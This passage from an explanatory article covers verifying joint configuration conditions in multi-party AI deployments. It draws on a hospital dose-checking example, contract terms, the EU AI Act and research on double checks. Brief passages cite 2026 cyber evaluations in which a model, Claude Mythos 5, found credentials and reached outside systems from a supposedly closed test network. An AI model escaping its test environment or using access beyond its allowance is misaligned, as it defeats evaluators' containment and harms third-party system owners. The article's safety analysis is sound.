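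Two of the board's recommendations for Mars Polar Lander apply directly to AI deployments. The first was that the team should go through a verification matrix at each remaining major review. The matrix, which is close to a coverage table, would cover every requirement, including the interface documents. The second was that the technical staff who use a piece of ground software should sign off on it. In the hospital, the pharmacists depend on the dose comparison, so under this rule one of them would have to sign off on the unit.

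### How much a check of the joint conditions is worth

A project with limited time can improve its existing checks or add checks of the joint conditions. Suppose a configuration contains ten errors. Seven each lie within a single party's part, and three are in joint conditions that nobody checks. If each party catches 95 percent of the errors in its own part, the parties miss an average of 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 of the seven, plus all three errors in the joint conditions.

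| Arrangement | Missed within parts | Missed in joint conditions | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection within parts | 0.35 | 3.00 | 3.35 |
| 99% detection within parts | 0.07 | 3.00 | 3.07 |
| 95% within parts, plus an 80% check of the joint conditions | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Both improvements remove four-fifths of the errors they apply to. Raising the parties' catch rate from 95 to 99 percent cuts the missed errors within parts from 0.35 to 0.07, and the new check cuts the missed errors in joint conditions from 3 to 0.6. The new check removes far more errors because more were being missed in the joint conditions. Even a poor check that caught only a tenth of those errors would remove 0.3, slightly more than the 0.28 removed by raising the parties' catch rate.

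These numbers are illustrative, and nobody on a real project will know exactly how its errors divide. But the conclusion holds for a wide range of splits. Raising detection within parts from 95 to 99 percent catches more errors than adding an 80 percent check of the joint conditions only if there are more than 20 errors within parts for every error in a joint condition. Anyone who believes the ratio is that high should have evidence for it, and checks that leave out the joint conditions can't provide it.

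The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes both improvements require equal resources. If one of the seven errors could kill a patient and the three others would only cause inconvenience, the hospital should look for that one first.

### Turning the table into contract terms

A row in the hospital's coverage table doesn't bind the integrator unless the integrator has agreed to it. The National Security Agency and its partners advise organisations to consider the security requirements of the deployment environment when they draft contracts for AI products. They also recommend identifying each stakeholder's role and how the stakeholder is accountable for fulfilling it. The Irregular incidents have since prompted more specific proposals for contracts with evaluators, mostly from commentators and lawyers. None comes with evidence of how well it works in practice.

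The first term is **scope**. Security testing contracts already list the targets, the excluded systems and the conditions for stopping. SC Media's commentary on these contracts points out that such terms assume the test environment behaves as both sides think it does. The scope should therefore also describe the configuration: what network access the run has, which safeguards are off, and what the prompt tells the model about both. Attaching the coverage table and the two lists of assumptions and guarantees is a simple way to do this.

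A general reference to good practice is a weak substitute for listing the settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, has a guide for outside evaluators called *Best Practice*. It covers automated tests in detail but leaves the configuration of test environments for AI agents to other documents, so an evaluator could follow it fully without having to show that a network was closed.

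A clause that requires **proof of isolation** is stronger than one that only promises isolation. If the contract only states that the environment is isolated and this turns out to be false, the customer may have a legal claim, but the network is still open. A clause requiring proof might read: "Before each run, the evaluator will attempt an outside connection from the machine that the model controls, and will give the customer the dated result and the network policy in force." The SC Media column also recommends including the network policy in force in a dated record of every run.

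The column proposes a broader trigger for **incident notice**. An ordinary clause requires the evaluator to tell a customer when something happens to that customer's data or in that customer's test. The proposed clause also requires notice of a serious fault in any configuration or shared service that the customer's runs passed through, even if someone else's test revealed it. The notice would list the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, and whether there was any outside network activity. Irrelevant faults elsewhere in the evaluator's systems would not require notice.

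The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that organisations ask whether their agreements require notice of incidents that begin at a vendor and affect them, even if they have no contract with that vendor. For example, the hospital could require the developer to pass on what it learns from its own evaluators. The firm reasons that the party that caused an incident often holds the main evidence and may not look at it until something unrelated prompts a review.

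The last term is the **right to learn later which runs were affected**. When a fault is found, the customer can ask the evaluator to compare its past runs with the faulty configuration and report the result. The parties have to agree on this before the first run, because the evaluator might otherwise delete the records needed for the comparison. They also have to agree on a long enough retention period. In the Irregular tests, a January incident came to light only in August, so the evidence could have been deleted under a six-month limit.

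The column's author expects this right to help small customers most, because large laboratories can often get answers through their working relationships with evaluators. But small customers also have the least power to insist on it, so a hospital may have to accept a developer's standard terms. The hospital can then record the missing guarantee in its own table and decide whether to use the system without it.

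### What the EU AI Act assigns

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. The owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package had no agreement with anyone about that test. A law can impose duties without an agreement, and the European Union's AI Act assigns them by role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system. In the hospital example, the integrator is probably the provider of the assistant, and the hospital is the deployer.

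Article 25 covers the value chain, meaning the companies that supply a system and its parts. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An integrator that turns a general assistant into a dose checker could become a provider in this last way. Under an amendment of July 2026, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so the integrator should read the original provider's terms before relying on its help.

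Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring parties to match assumptions with guarantees. It doesn't specify which conditions they must write down, although the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms.

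The European Commission's *Article 26*, as worded in May 2026, requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the instructions for use call for a pharmacist to respond at any hour, an alert inbox that nobody reads at night would be hard to reconcile with the oversight duty.

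The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for the companies that build on them. *Annex XII* sets out the minimum content, which includes the format of the model's inputs and outputs, the relevant software versions, and how the model interacts with outside software. This documentation would help with some joint conditions. But the list doesn't include separate safety classifiers or the scale of their scores, so a developer could complete every item and leave the hospital's threshold error in place.

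Most of these duties are not yet in force. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. National Law Review lists medical devices among the products whose built-in AI gets the longest delay. If the dose checker is high-risk because it is part of a medical device, these dates apply.

| Provision | Who has the duty at the hospital | Applies from |
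|---|---|---|
| Article 25(2): help for a new provider | Developer, if the integrator has repurposed its system | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 25(4): written agreement | Integrator and its suppliers | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 26: deployer's duties | Hospital | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 53(1)(b): documentation | Developer | August 2, 2025 |

Articles 25 and 26 apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) says that the Commission must still adopt further rules for systems built into products, so the hospital's exact duties may change. In late 2026, the integrator can already demand the developer's documentation, but it needs a contract for nearly everything else.

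The Act's roles also fit some arrangements badly. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, notes that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles the Act defines. For example, none of these articles clearly gives a company like Irregular a duty to show the developer that a test environment is closed.

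### One accountable owner or shared liability

Contracts and laws mostly place duties on organisations, and inside an organisation a duty can easily belong to no one. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He described how so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible for it.

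*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) describes two sides of this difficulty. If we hold individuals responsible for what a large organisation did, we may punish people who couldn't have prevented it. If we hold only the organisation responsible, all its members are equally to blame or equally excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson also examines the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If it excuses one person, it excuses everyone, and nobody is responsible. A similar excuse arises in checking when each party skips a check because it assumes another party will have made it.

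Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that such conclusions are drawn too quickly and arise mainly from the method of analysis. Thompson himself thinks that investigators can usually find more individual responsibility than they expect if they describe the failure precisely. For example, they may be unable to say who caused an oil spill but able to say who left out a standard precaution when drilling the well. The same advice applies to the rows of a coverage table. "Both files use micrograms" is specific enough for the chief pharmacist to answer for, while nobody can really answer for "safe integration".

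*Joint and several liability* helps victims because an injured person can recover the full compensation from any of the companies responsible, without first proving how much each one contributed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes this approach, according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev, an anonymous guide and so a weak authority on the law. The rule gives every company a financial reason to care about joint conditions, including the parts it doesn't control. But it applies only after the harm and doesn't assign a particular engineer to compare two files before the launch, so four companies that might all have to pay can still each expect another to do the comparing.

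Giving each check a single accountable owner solves that problem but creates others. The owner may become a scapegoat, especially if the check needs information or authority that they lack. The chief pharmacist can't give orders to the integrator's engineers, so making her the owner of the unit condition is fair only if the contract lets her see the calculator's unit and insist on a correction. Fear of blame can also silence people. After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, NASA's board found that members of the Mars Polar Lander team had become defensive, which hindered communication and kept them from passing concerns upwards.

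Thompson proposes investigating past failures mainly to improve the organisation, then naming specific people to monitor its structure and change it where necessary. They need both independence and knowledge, which he acknowledges can conflict. The integrator's engineer knows the calculator best but works for a company that wants to launch, while the chief pharmacist is independent of that company but may know little about its software. Having the engineer make the comparison and the pharmacist answer for the result provides some knowledge and some independence.

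Somebody also has to own the table, add rows when the system changes, and get the empty cells filled. The board reviewing Mars Polar Lander kept encountering the question "Who's in charge?" and recommended a single mission manager. The National Security Agency and its partners want whoever is accountable for an organisation's cybersecurity to be accountable for its AI systems' security too. Thompson concedes the irony that solving the problem of many hands requires more people, though with more precisely defined responsibilities.

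A project should therefore have both an accountable owner, who gets the check done, and shared liability, which compensates the victims if the check fails. The owner matters more before launch. The table has to name both the owner and the checker. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises the official report on the attacks of September 11, 2001 for sentences such as "information was not shared", which don't show whose job needs to change. A cell that contains only "units verified" has the same defect. It should name the engineer who will compare the two files, so that the chief pharmacist knows whom to ask.

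## Deciding when a second checker is worth having

Once every row of a coverage table has a check, the parties can consider adding a second check to some rows. A second check can greatly reduce the remaining errors if the two checkers' misses are unrelated. For example, suppose 10 percent of a configuration's settings are wrong and each checker catches 95 percent of the errors it sees. The first check leaves 0.5 percent of the settings wrong, and the second leaves 0.025 percent.

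The gain looks smaller when counted in errors. In 1,000 settings with 100 errors, the first checker finds 95, and the second finds 4.75 of the remaining five on average. If both checks take the same time, each error the second checker finds takes 20 times as much work. The extra work may be worthwhile if one of those five errors could kill a patient. But second checkers usually find fewer than 4.75, because some errors are hard for anyone to see and people often check less carefully when they share the job.

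### Errors that are hard for both checkers

The calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to miss, which is rarely true. Almost any pharmacist would notice a limit a thousand times too high, but many might miss one that is wrong only for patients with kidney disease.

Let *m* be the chance that a checker misses a particular error, and let *p* be the average of *m* over all errors. Two equally good checkers who work separately both miss that error with probability *m* × *m*. Averaging *m*² over all errors gives:

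P(both miss) = *p*² + Var(*m*)

Var(*m*), the variance of *m*, measures how much errors differ in difficulty. If all errors are equally hard to catch, the variance is zero and the pair misses a fraction *p*² of them, as in the simple calculation. Any difference in difficulty makes the pair miss more.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed this reasoning for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Some critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, in the hope that they won't all fail at once. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, even versions developed independently fail together with a probability higher than *p*². The same reasoning applies to people looking for errors in a configuration.

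Suppose that for 90 percent of errors, a checker has a 1 percent chance of missing each one, and for the other 10 percent, it has a 41 percent chance.

| Kind of error | Share of all errors | One checker misses | Both checkers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 16.81% |
| All errors | 100% | 5% | 1.69% |

Each checker still catches 95 percent of errors on average, but together they miss 1.69 percent, almost seven times the 0.25 percent that the simple calculation gives. If 10 percent of the settings start out wrong, 0.169 percent of all settings are still wrong after both checks, instead of 0.025 percent.

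Hard errors make up only a tenth of all errors but 82 percent of those the first checker misses. The second checker therefore gets a much harder set of errors and catches only 66 percent of them. A third checker would catch 59 percent of the errors that remain.

Both checks in this example are independent. Hiding the first answer stops one checker from influencing the other, but a hard error is still just as hard to see. A checker who uses a different method can have an easier time seeing it. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods, and finds that this makes simultaneous failures less likely.

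For example, suppose the hospital's second checker enters test orders and watches for warnings instead of reading the limit table. This tester misses 15 percent of the errors that are easy for a reader to catch, but only 1 percent of the hard ones. Overall, the tester misses 13.6 percent of errors, nearly three times as many as a second reader. But a reader and a tester together miss only 0.18 percent, compared with 1.69 percent for two readers. A checker who misses more errors can therefore be a much better choice than a second reader if they use a different method.

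These percentages are invented, and a real project would struggle to measure its own. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. Even showing with 95 percent confidence that two checkers jointly miss fewer than 0.25 percent of errors would take a test on about 1,200 known errors, with each error caught by at least one checker. A project that claims a figure like 0.025 percent has probably just multiplied the checkers' separate miss rates, which assumes that they fail independently.

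### What double checks achieve in hospitals

The most direct evidence about second checkers comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a drug before giving it. The evidence that this double-checking helps is weaker than its popularity suggests.

Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, found only one controlled trial of double checking in a real hospital. It ran for 46 weeks in three wards of an Australian geriatric unit. Two of the wards switched between one nurse and two, and the third used two nurses throughout. Nurses working alone made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses, and pairs made 2.12, or 29 percent fewer. Using one nurse saved 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, so preventing each error took about 20 extra hours of nursing time. The trial's researchers were unsure whether patients benefited.

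A later review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2020), reached a similar conclusion from 13 studies. Ten were observational, two were randomised trials, and one was a randomised experiment in a simulated setting. Koyama and colleagues rated only three as good quality. One of those linked double checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. No study measured whether double checking reduced harm to patients. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so it is hard to know what most of the others tested.

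Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, did make this distinction. Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and recorded how the nurses checked each one. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

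| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses nearly always complied with the policy, but their checks were almost never independent. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check than without one, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. This is good evidence that primed checks don't achieve anything close to a 95 percent reduction. We can conclude almost nothing about independent checks from these data, because the nurses made only 36 of them.

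Double checks looked more useful when they were optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 0.71 times as high when they did (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses may check more carefully when they have decided that a dose needs it. But careful nurses may also be more likely to ask for a second check, and an observational study can't easily separate these explanations.

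The checks took 6.4 minutes each on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, about six times the Australian trial's figure. A hospital may find it easier to justify time spent checking a setting than a dose, because each setting is used many times. A wrong limit in the dose-checking assistant affects every later order for that drug until somebody corrects it.

Simulations give some idea of why double checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had the chance to intercept 29 errors at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't recognise the mistake. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check. A form with two signatures would not have revealed either problem. A documented double check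 is not necessarily an independent one, according to the systematic review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*.

### The case for selective double checks

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that works to prevent drug errors, accepts many of these criticisms but still thinks some double checks are worth the effort. Its *Independent Double Checks* argues that hospitals should use fewer of them, at the most dangerous points, and make sure they are truly independent.

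ISMP's main evidence is that independent double checks have caught up to 95 percent of errors, which would cut an error rate of 10 percent to 0.5 percent. Two pharmacy studies support the figure, including one that tested checkers with deliberately introduced errors. But ISMP also lists much lower results. In a simulated emergency, a double check caught every case where a nurse had picked up the wrong vial, but only 33 percent of errors in weight-based doses. The same kind of check can therefore work well for one error and poorly for another, so 95 percent is a risky assumption for an untested setting.

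ISMP's explanation for the failures is useful for configuration checks. ISMP distinguishes random slips by one person, such as miscalculating a dose, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as misreading a badly designed label. A second person is unlikely to make the same slip, so an independent check usually catches it. But a badly designed label or an outdated drug handbook can mislead both people, causing a common-cause error.

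Independence is also less popular than it should be. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners regarded it as essential and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. As an example of a bad request, ISMP describes a nurse who holds up a syringe and says it contains 5 units of insulin before asking a colleague to check it, which leads the colleague to expect 5 units.

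*Medical error in neonatal units*, a recent survey of 89 Italian units that care for newborn babies, seems to be only weak evidence against selective checking. Units that double-checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year as units that double-checked the preparation of every drug. But units with no second check didn't differ significantly from those that checked every drug. If checking fewer drugs caused the extra errors, the units with no checks should have done worst. The units that checked selectively may report more of their errors, or may have introduced the checks because they had so many errors.

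The hospital studies therefore suggest only that primed double checks of everything use a lot of resources and probably achieve little. Independent checks of selected items could plausibly help, but there is little direct evidence from real wards.

### Why people check less carefully together

People often put less effort into a task when they do it as a group, which psychologists call *social loafing*. It is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what. If two engineers both sign a form that says "settings verified", nobody can later show that one of them missed an error the other caught.

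*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), by Dietlind Cymek, compared people who monitored an automated system alone with people who did so with a partner, all while doing other tasks. Partners who expected only their team's result to be evaluated each made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, two partners did no better than one person. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance each checked about as well as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did.

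Pairs also did no better than people working alone in an experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000), reported in *Automation bias and errors*. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. In a simulated flight, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, using an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of those events and followed 3.25 of those instructions, even though their other instruments were always accurate.

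Telling the students that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Students who were taught about the typical errors followed fewer wrong instructions on average (2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of similar studies, however, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent this bias. In the hospital, a pharmacist who sees no alert would be in a similar position to a student whose aid announces nothing.

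Pairs did much better in an experiment where each person inspected every item separately. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked participants to find the letter E in 320 blurred images that resembled mammograms, only a tenth of which contained one. People working alone found 40 percent of the letters, and pairs who couldn't see each other's results found 71 percent. Two people working alone would have found about 64 percent between them if their misses were unrelated, so there was no sign of loafing. The pairs also raised an average of 3.0 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for one person.

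These results are less contradictory than they look. In the two experiments where a second person added nothing, both partners watched the same system at the same time and had other work to do, so each could easily assume that the other was watching. In the letter search, both partners had to go through all the images and had no other task. This suggests that two people checking a configuration should each work through the rows and record an answer for each one. Looking at a shared screen together in a meeting is closer to what the pairs did when they monitored a system together.

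It is less clear how much harm comes from showing the second checker the first checker's results. In another part of the letter search, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly more than second inspectors. In the last quarter of the images, the marks stopped appearing, and the second inspectors found about as many letters as people working alone. Cymek concluded that neither arrangement was clearly better for the team as a whole.

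However, this was a mild test of priming, because the marks that the second inspectors saw were always correct and nobody could accept a wrong one. In a primed check of a configuration, the second engineer may see a wrong value next to a colleague's tick and accept it. Cymek also describes an earlier experiment in which participants had several tasks at once, and the second checkers did put in considerably less effort when they could see a reliable partner's results. A busy engineer is probably more like those participants.

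People can also become less attentive without spending less time. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected and marked the boards. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot.

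Both groups searched for about the same time, uncovered about the same area of each board, and rated their own effort similarly. Cymek and colleagues infer that the students who worked with the robot looked at the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. The evidence is limited, since it comes from five defects and the study did not measure attention directly. If the explanation is right, a record that the second checker spent twenty minutes on a file is poor evidence that the check was good. The same problem could arise when a person checks a configuration after an AI model has reviewed it.

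### When a second checker makes things worse

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that extra protection can reduce safety. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warns that adding guards could increase the risks they were supposed to reduce.

He has three mechanisms in mind. First, an added component can itself cause a failure, or fail for the same reason as the existing ones. For example, each new guard might secretly be working for the attackers. Second, people who know others are also on watch may do less. Third, an organisation that feels better protected may take more risks.

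All three problems can occur in configuration checking. A second engineer who can edit the settings may change one by accident. Two engineers may each rely on the other to catch mistakes. An integrator who knows that the hospital will check everything may work less carefully. Something like the third problem occurred in the 2026 cyber evaluations, where laboratories ran models with weakened safeguards and relied on a closed network.

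Whether these effects outweigh the benefit of a second checker depends on their size. Suppose one person working alone catches 95 percent of errors. Two people who each catch 78 percent also catch about 95 percent together, if their misses are unrelated. If sharing the job brings each of them below 78 percent, the pair catches fewer errors than one person alone. With the 25 percent drop from Cymek's monitoring experiment, each would catch 71 percent, and together they would catch about 92 percent. If some errors are hard for both of them, a smaller drop would cancel the benefit.

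Good checkers are more vulnerable to this than poor ones, because a poor checker working alone misses so many errors that even a less careful partner is likely to find some of them. If a lone checker catches 40 percent of errors, as in the letter search, a 25 percent drop leaves each partner catching 30 percent, and the two together still catch 51 percent.

Whether extra risk-taking cancels the benefit of a second check depends on how good that check is. In the earlier example with easy and hard errors, a second checker cut the missed errors from 5 percent to 1.69 percent, so the integrator would have to make almost three times as many errors to cancel the benefit. But if a primed check removes only a tenth of the remaining errors, an 11 percent increase in the integrator's errors would cancel the benefit.

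Sagan's argument therefore applies to badly arranged redundancy, and it fails when the arrangement removes the mechanisms he describes. A second checker with read-only access can't change a setting by accident. Using a different source or method makes it less likely that both checkers will miss the same error. Individual feedback restored the team's advantage in Cymek's monitoring experiment. Extra risk-taking is the hardest mechanism to remove, because people may not notice that they are doing it. One precaution is to hold each party's check to the same standard whether or not a second check exists, and to reject "someone else is checking that too" as a reason to drop a safeguard.

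### Which settings to check twice

Every row of similar importance should have a first check before any of them gets a second. In the calculation at the start, a first check finds 95 errors and a second finds fewer than five more. ISMP gives an example from cancer treatment in which this order isn't followed. A nurse may recalculate a patient's body surface area after the prescriber, the computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have already checked it, while nobody verifies that the patient is on the right day of the treatment cycle.

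The parties should then ask whether anything would work better than a second person. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, ISMP places checklists and double checks fourth in a list of seven strategies for reducing errors. ISMP itself recommends barcode scanning over a manual double check for confirming the right drug, dose and patient. A program that blocks comparisons between micrograms and milligrams has a similar advantage at the hospital because it isn't affected by fatigue or too much trust in a colleague, though someone still has to check that it works.

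A second human check makes most sense for a setting with these properties:

- A wrong value could cause serious harm.
- Nobody would notice the error in normal use.
- Finding the error requires judgment that software can't easily replace.
- The second person can use a different source or method.

The hospital's settings come out differently on these criteria.

| Setting or joint condition | What happens if it is wrong | Best use of extra effort |
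|---|---|---|
| Limits for high-risk drugs | Overdoses may cause no warning | A second pharmacist works out each limit from another reference |
| Limits for low-risk drugs | Warnings may be missing, with little harm | One check, plus a second check of a small sample |
| Units of the calculator and limit table | Overdoses may cause no warning | Software that rejects mismatched units |
| Alert threshold and score scale | Alerts may never be sent | Software that rejects a threshold outside the scale, and a second person who judges whether the value is sensible |
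| Alert address and staff rota | Nobody reads alerts at night | A test message at 02:00 that someone has to answer |
| User roles | Staff may be able to change things they shouldn't | A second check only for accounts that can change limits |

The hospital can also estimate how much work a second check takes. Suppose the table has 500 limits and 1 percent of them, or five, are wrong. The first pharmacist misses 5 percent of these errors, or 0.25 on average, and the second catches 66 percent of what the first missed, or about 0.17. If checking each limit takes two minutes, the second check takes about 17 hours, which is about 100 hours of work for each error it finds.

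That much time is worth spending on a limit that could let a fatal overdose through, but not on the limit for a vitamin. If only 50 of the 500 drugs are dangerous, checking just those takes less than two hours. The hospital then gets most of the safety benefit in a tenth of the time, as long as it has correctly identified the dangerous drugs. Because safety depends on that list, it is a good candidate for a second check.

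The closed network in the cyber evaluations also had all four properties. A laboratory and Irregular could have checked it by different methods, with the laboratory trying to reach the internet from the model's machine while Irregular's engineers inspected the network settings.

### Keeping the second check blind

A check isn't independent just because the second person works alone. The value already in the file can suggest an answer, even if the first checker's tick is hidden. The second checker should therefore work out the correct value before looking at the one in force:

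1. The accountable owner gives the second checker the requirement and the source material, without the current value or the first checker's result.
2. The second checker works out what the value should be and records it.
3. A third person or a program compares the two checkers' answers with each other and with the value in force.
4. If any of them differ, the checkers explain their reasoning to the accountable owner, who has the setting corrected if necessary.

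This procedure would have caught the hospital's threshold error. A second engineer who received the hospital's request and the developer's description of the score scale would have written down 0.85, and the engineers would then have discussed why the settings field contained 85. A second engineer who instead opened the settings page with the request in hand would have seen the expected number and might well have approved it.

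The second checker needs specific questions rather than a general instruction to look for problems. In a simulation that Alsulami and colleagues describe, nurses checking pumps for cancer drugs found 3 of 20 patient identity errors with an old checklist that had no specific item about identity, and 16 of 20 with a new checklist that had one. Detection of pump programming errors did not differ significantly. The new checklist improved the check it added, so "confirm the unit in both files" is likely to work better than "confirm that the files are correct".

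The checkers also shouldn't discuss their answers until both have recorded them. ISMP lists deference to authority among the common reasons for failed double checks, since a junior colleague may hesitate to question a senior one or be too easily persuaded. Once both answers are recorded, the junior colleague can't drop a correct one unnoticed. The accountable owner should settle any disagreement by checking the source, because the more senior checker may be wrong.

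Blind checking produces more disagreements, some of which will be false alarms. Cymek cites a mammography study in which readers who couldn't see each other's results detected slightly more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms. A false alarm about a configuration usually means a few minutes of discussion before launch. If the checkers disagree constantly, the source material is probably ambiguous and needs correcting.

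A small organisation may not have a second person who doesn't already know the answer. It can ask another party for help, since the integrator's engineer and the hospital's pharmacist can each check some of the other organisation's settings. If nobody else is available, the first checker can repeat the work later without looking at the original notes. ISMP considers a delayed self-check valuable when an independent check isn't possible, but warns that people are better at finding others' errors than their own.

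### Making each checker's work identifiable

Each checker should record a separate answer for every row, with their name, the source they used and the value they worked out. A joint signature hides who did what and removes one of the main reasons to work carefully. With separate answers, the accountable owner can see, for example, that one pharmacist found a wrong limit that the other missed.

The checkers should know in advance that they will get individual feedback. In Cymek's monitoring experiment, expecting this feedback was enough to restore the benefit of a second person. Once the two lists have been compared, the feedback can simply cover the errors each checker found, the errors they missed and their false alarms. It should not cover how long they took, since the students who worked with the robot spent as much time as the others and still missed more defects.

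Accountability imposed by managers may not always improve performance. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied airline pilots using automated systems in simulated flights and found that making the pilots formally accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. However, the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. The study is still a reason not to expect much improvement from adding a person's name to a form.

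Showing second checkers that their work matters may help. Cymek describes an experiment in which people who reviewed a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the first reviewer was less reliable. The accountable owner can therefore keep the first checker's identity from the second checker, and share real cases in which a second check found something. If a second check has found nothing for a long time, the owner should find out whether the settings are correct or the checker has stopped looking properly.

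The second checker also needs enough time and no competing task. Loafing was strongest in the experiments where people were doing several things at once, and hospital staff often cite interruptions and heavy workloads as obstacles to double checking. If the chief pharmacist can spare only two undisturbed hours, it is better for her to check the 50 most dangerous limits properly than to sign for all 500.

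## Using AI models as reviewers

A language model can read every file in the hospital project in minutes, which the chief pharmacist can't do in two undisturbed hours. It is most useful for comparing the configuration files with the coverage table and listing every row that the files contradict or don't settle. It can also look for contradictions between the prompt, the tool permissions and the network rules, such as a prompt that rules out internet access when the network policy allows it. When someone proposes a change, the model can list the affected rows so their owners know what to check again.

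A review of documents can't establish that a network is closed. Another file may override the one under review, or a route may exist that no file describes, such as the credentials that Claude Mythos 5 found during its task. A reviewer can report only that the files describe a closed network, so somebody still has to try to connect from the model's machine. An AI agent could run that test, but the evidence would be the failed connection, not the agent's opinion of the files.

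### A review of the hospital's files

Suppose the integrator gives an AI reviewer only the integrator's own files: the prompt, the calculator's code, the alert threshold and the alert address. The calculator returns milligrams and the threshold is 85, and nothing in these files conflicts with either. A good reviewer may ask what unit the limit table uses, but it can't find the mismatch because the word "micrograms" appears only in the hospital's file.

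The hospital then adds its limit table and staff rota. The reviewer can now report that the calculator returns milligrams, that the limit table is in micrograms, and that the code compares the two numbers without converting either. If it cites the line in each file, an engineer can confirm the error in a minute or two.

| Files the reviewer has | Units | Alert threshold | Night alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
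| Integrator's | Can only ask | Can only ask | Can only ask |
| Integrator's and hospital's | Finds the mismatch | Can only ask | Finds that nobody is assigned to the inbox at night |
| Integrator's, hospital's and developer's | Finds the mismatch | Finds that no score can reach 85 | Finds that nobody is assigned to the inbox at night |

For checking joint conditions, one reviewer with all the parties' files is more useful than four reviewers who each see one party's files. The parties may need contract terms that let them share the files, though this review needs no patient data or passwords. Even with all the files, the reviewer can't tell whether the pharmacist on the rota opens the inbox.

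### How many errors AI reviewers find

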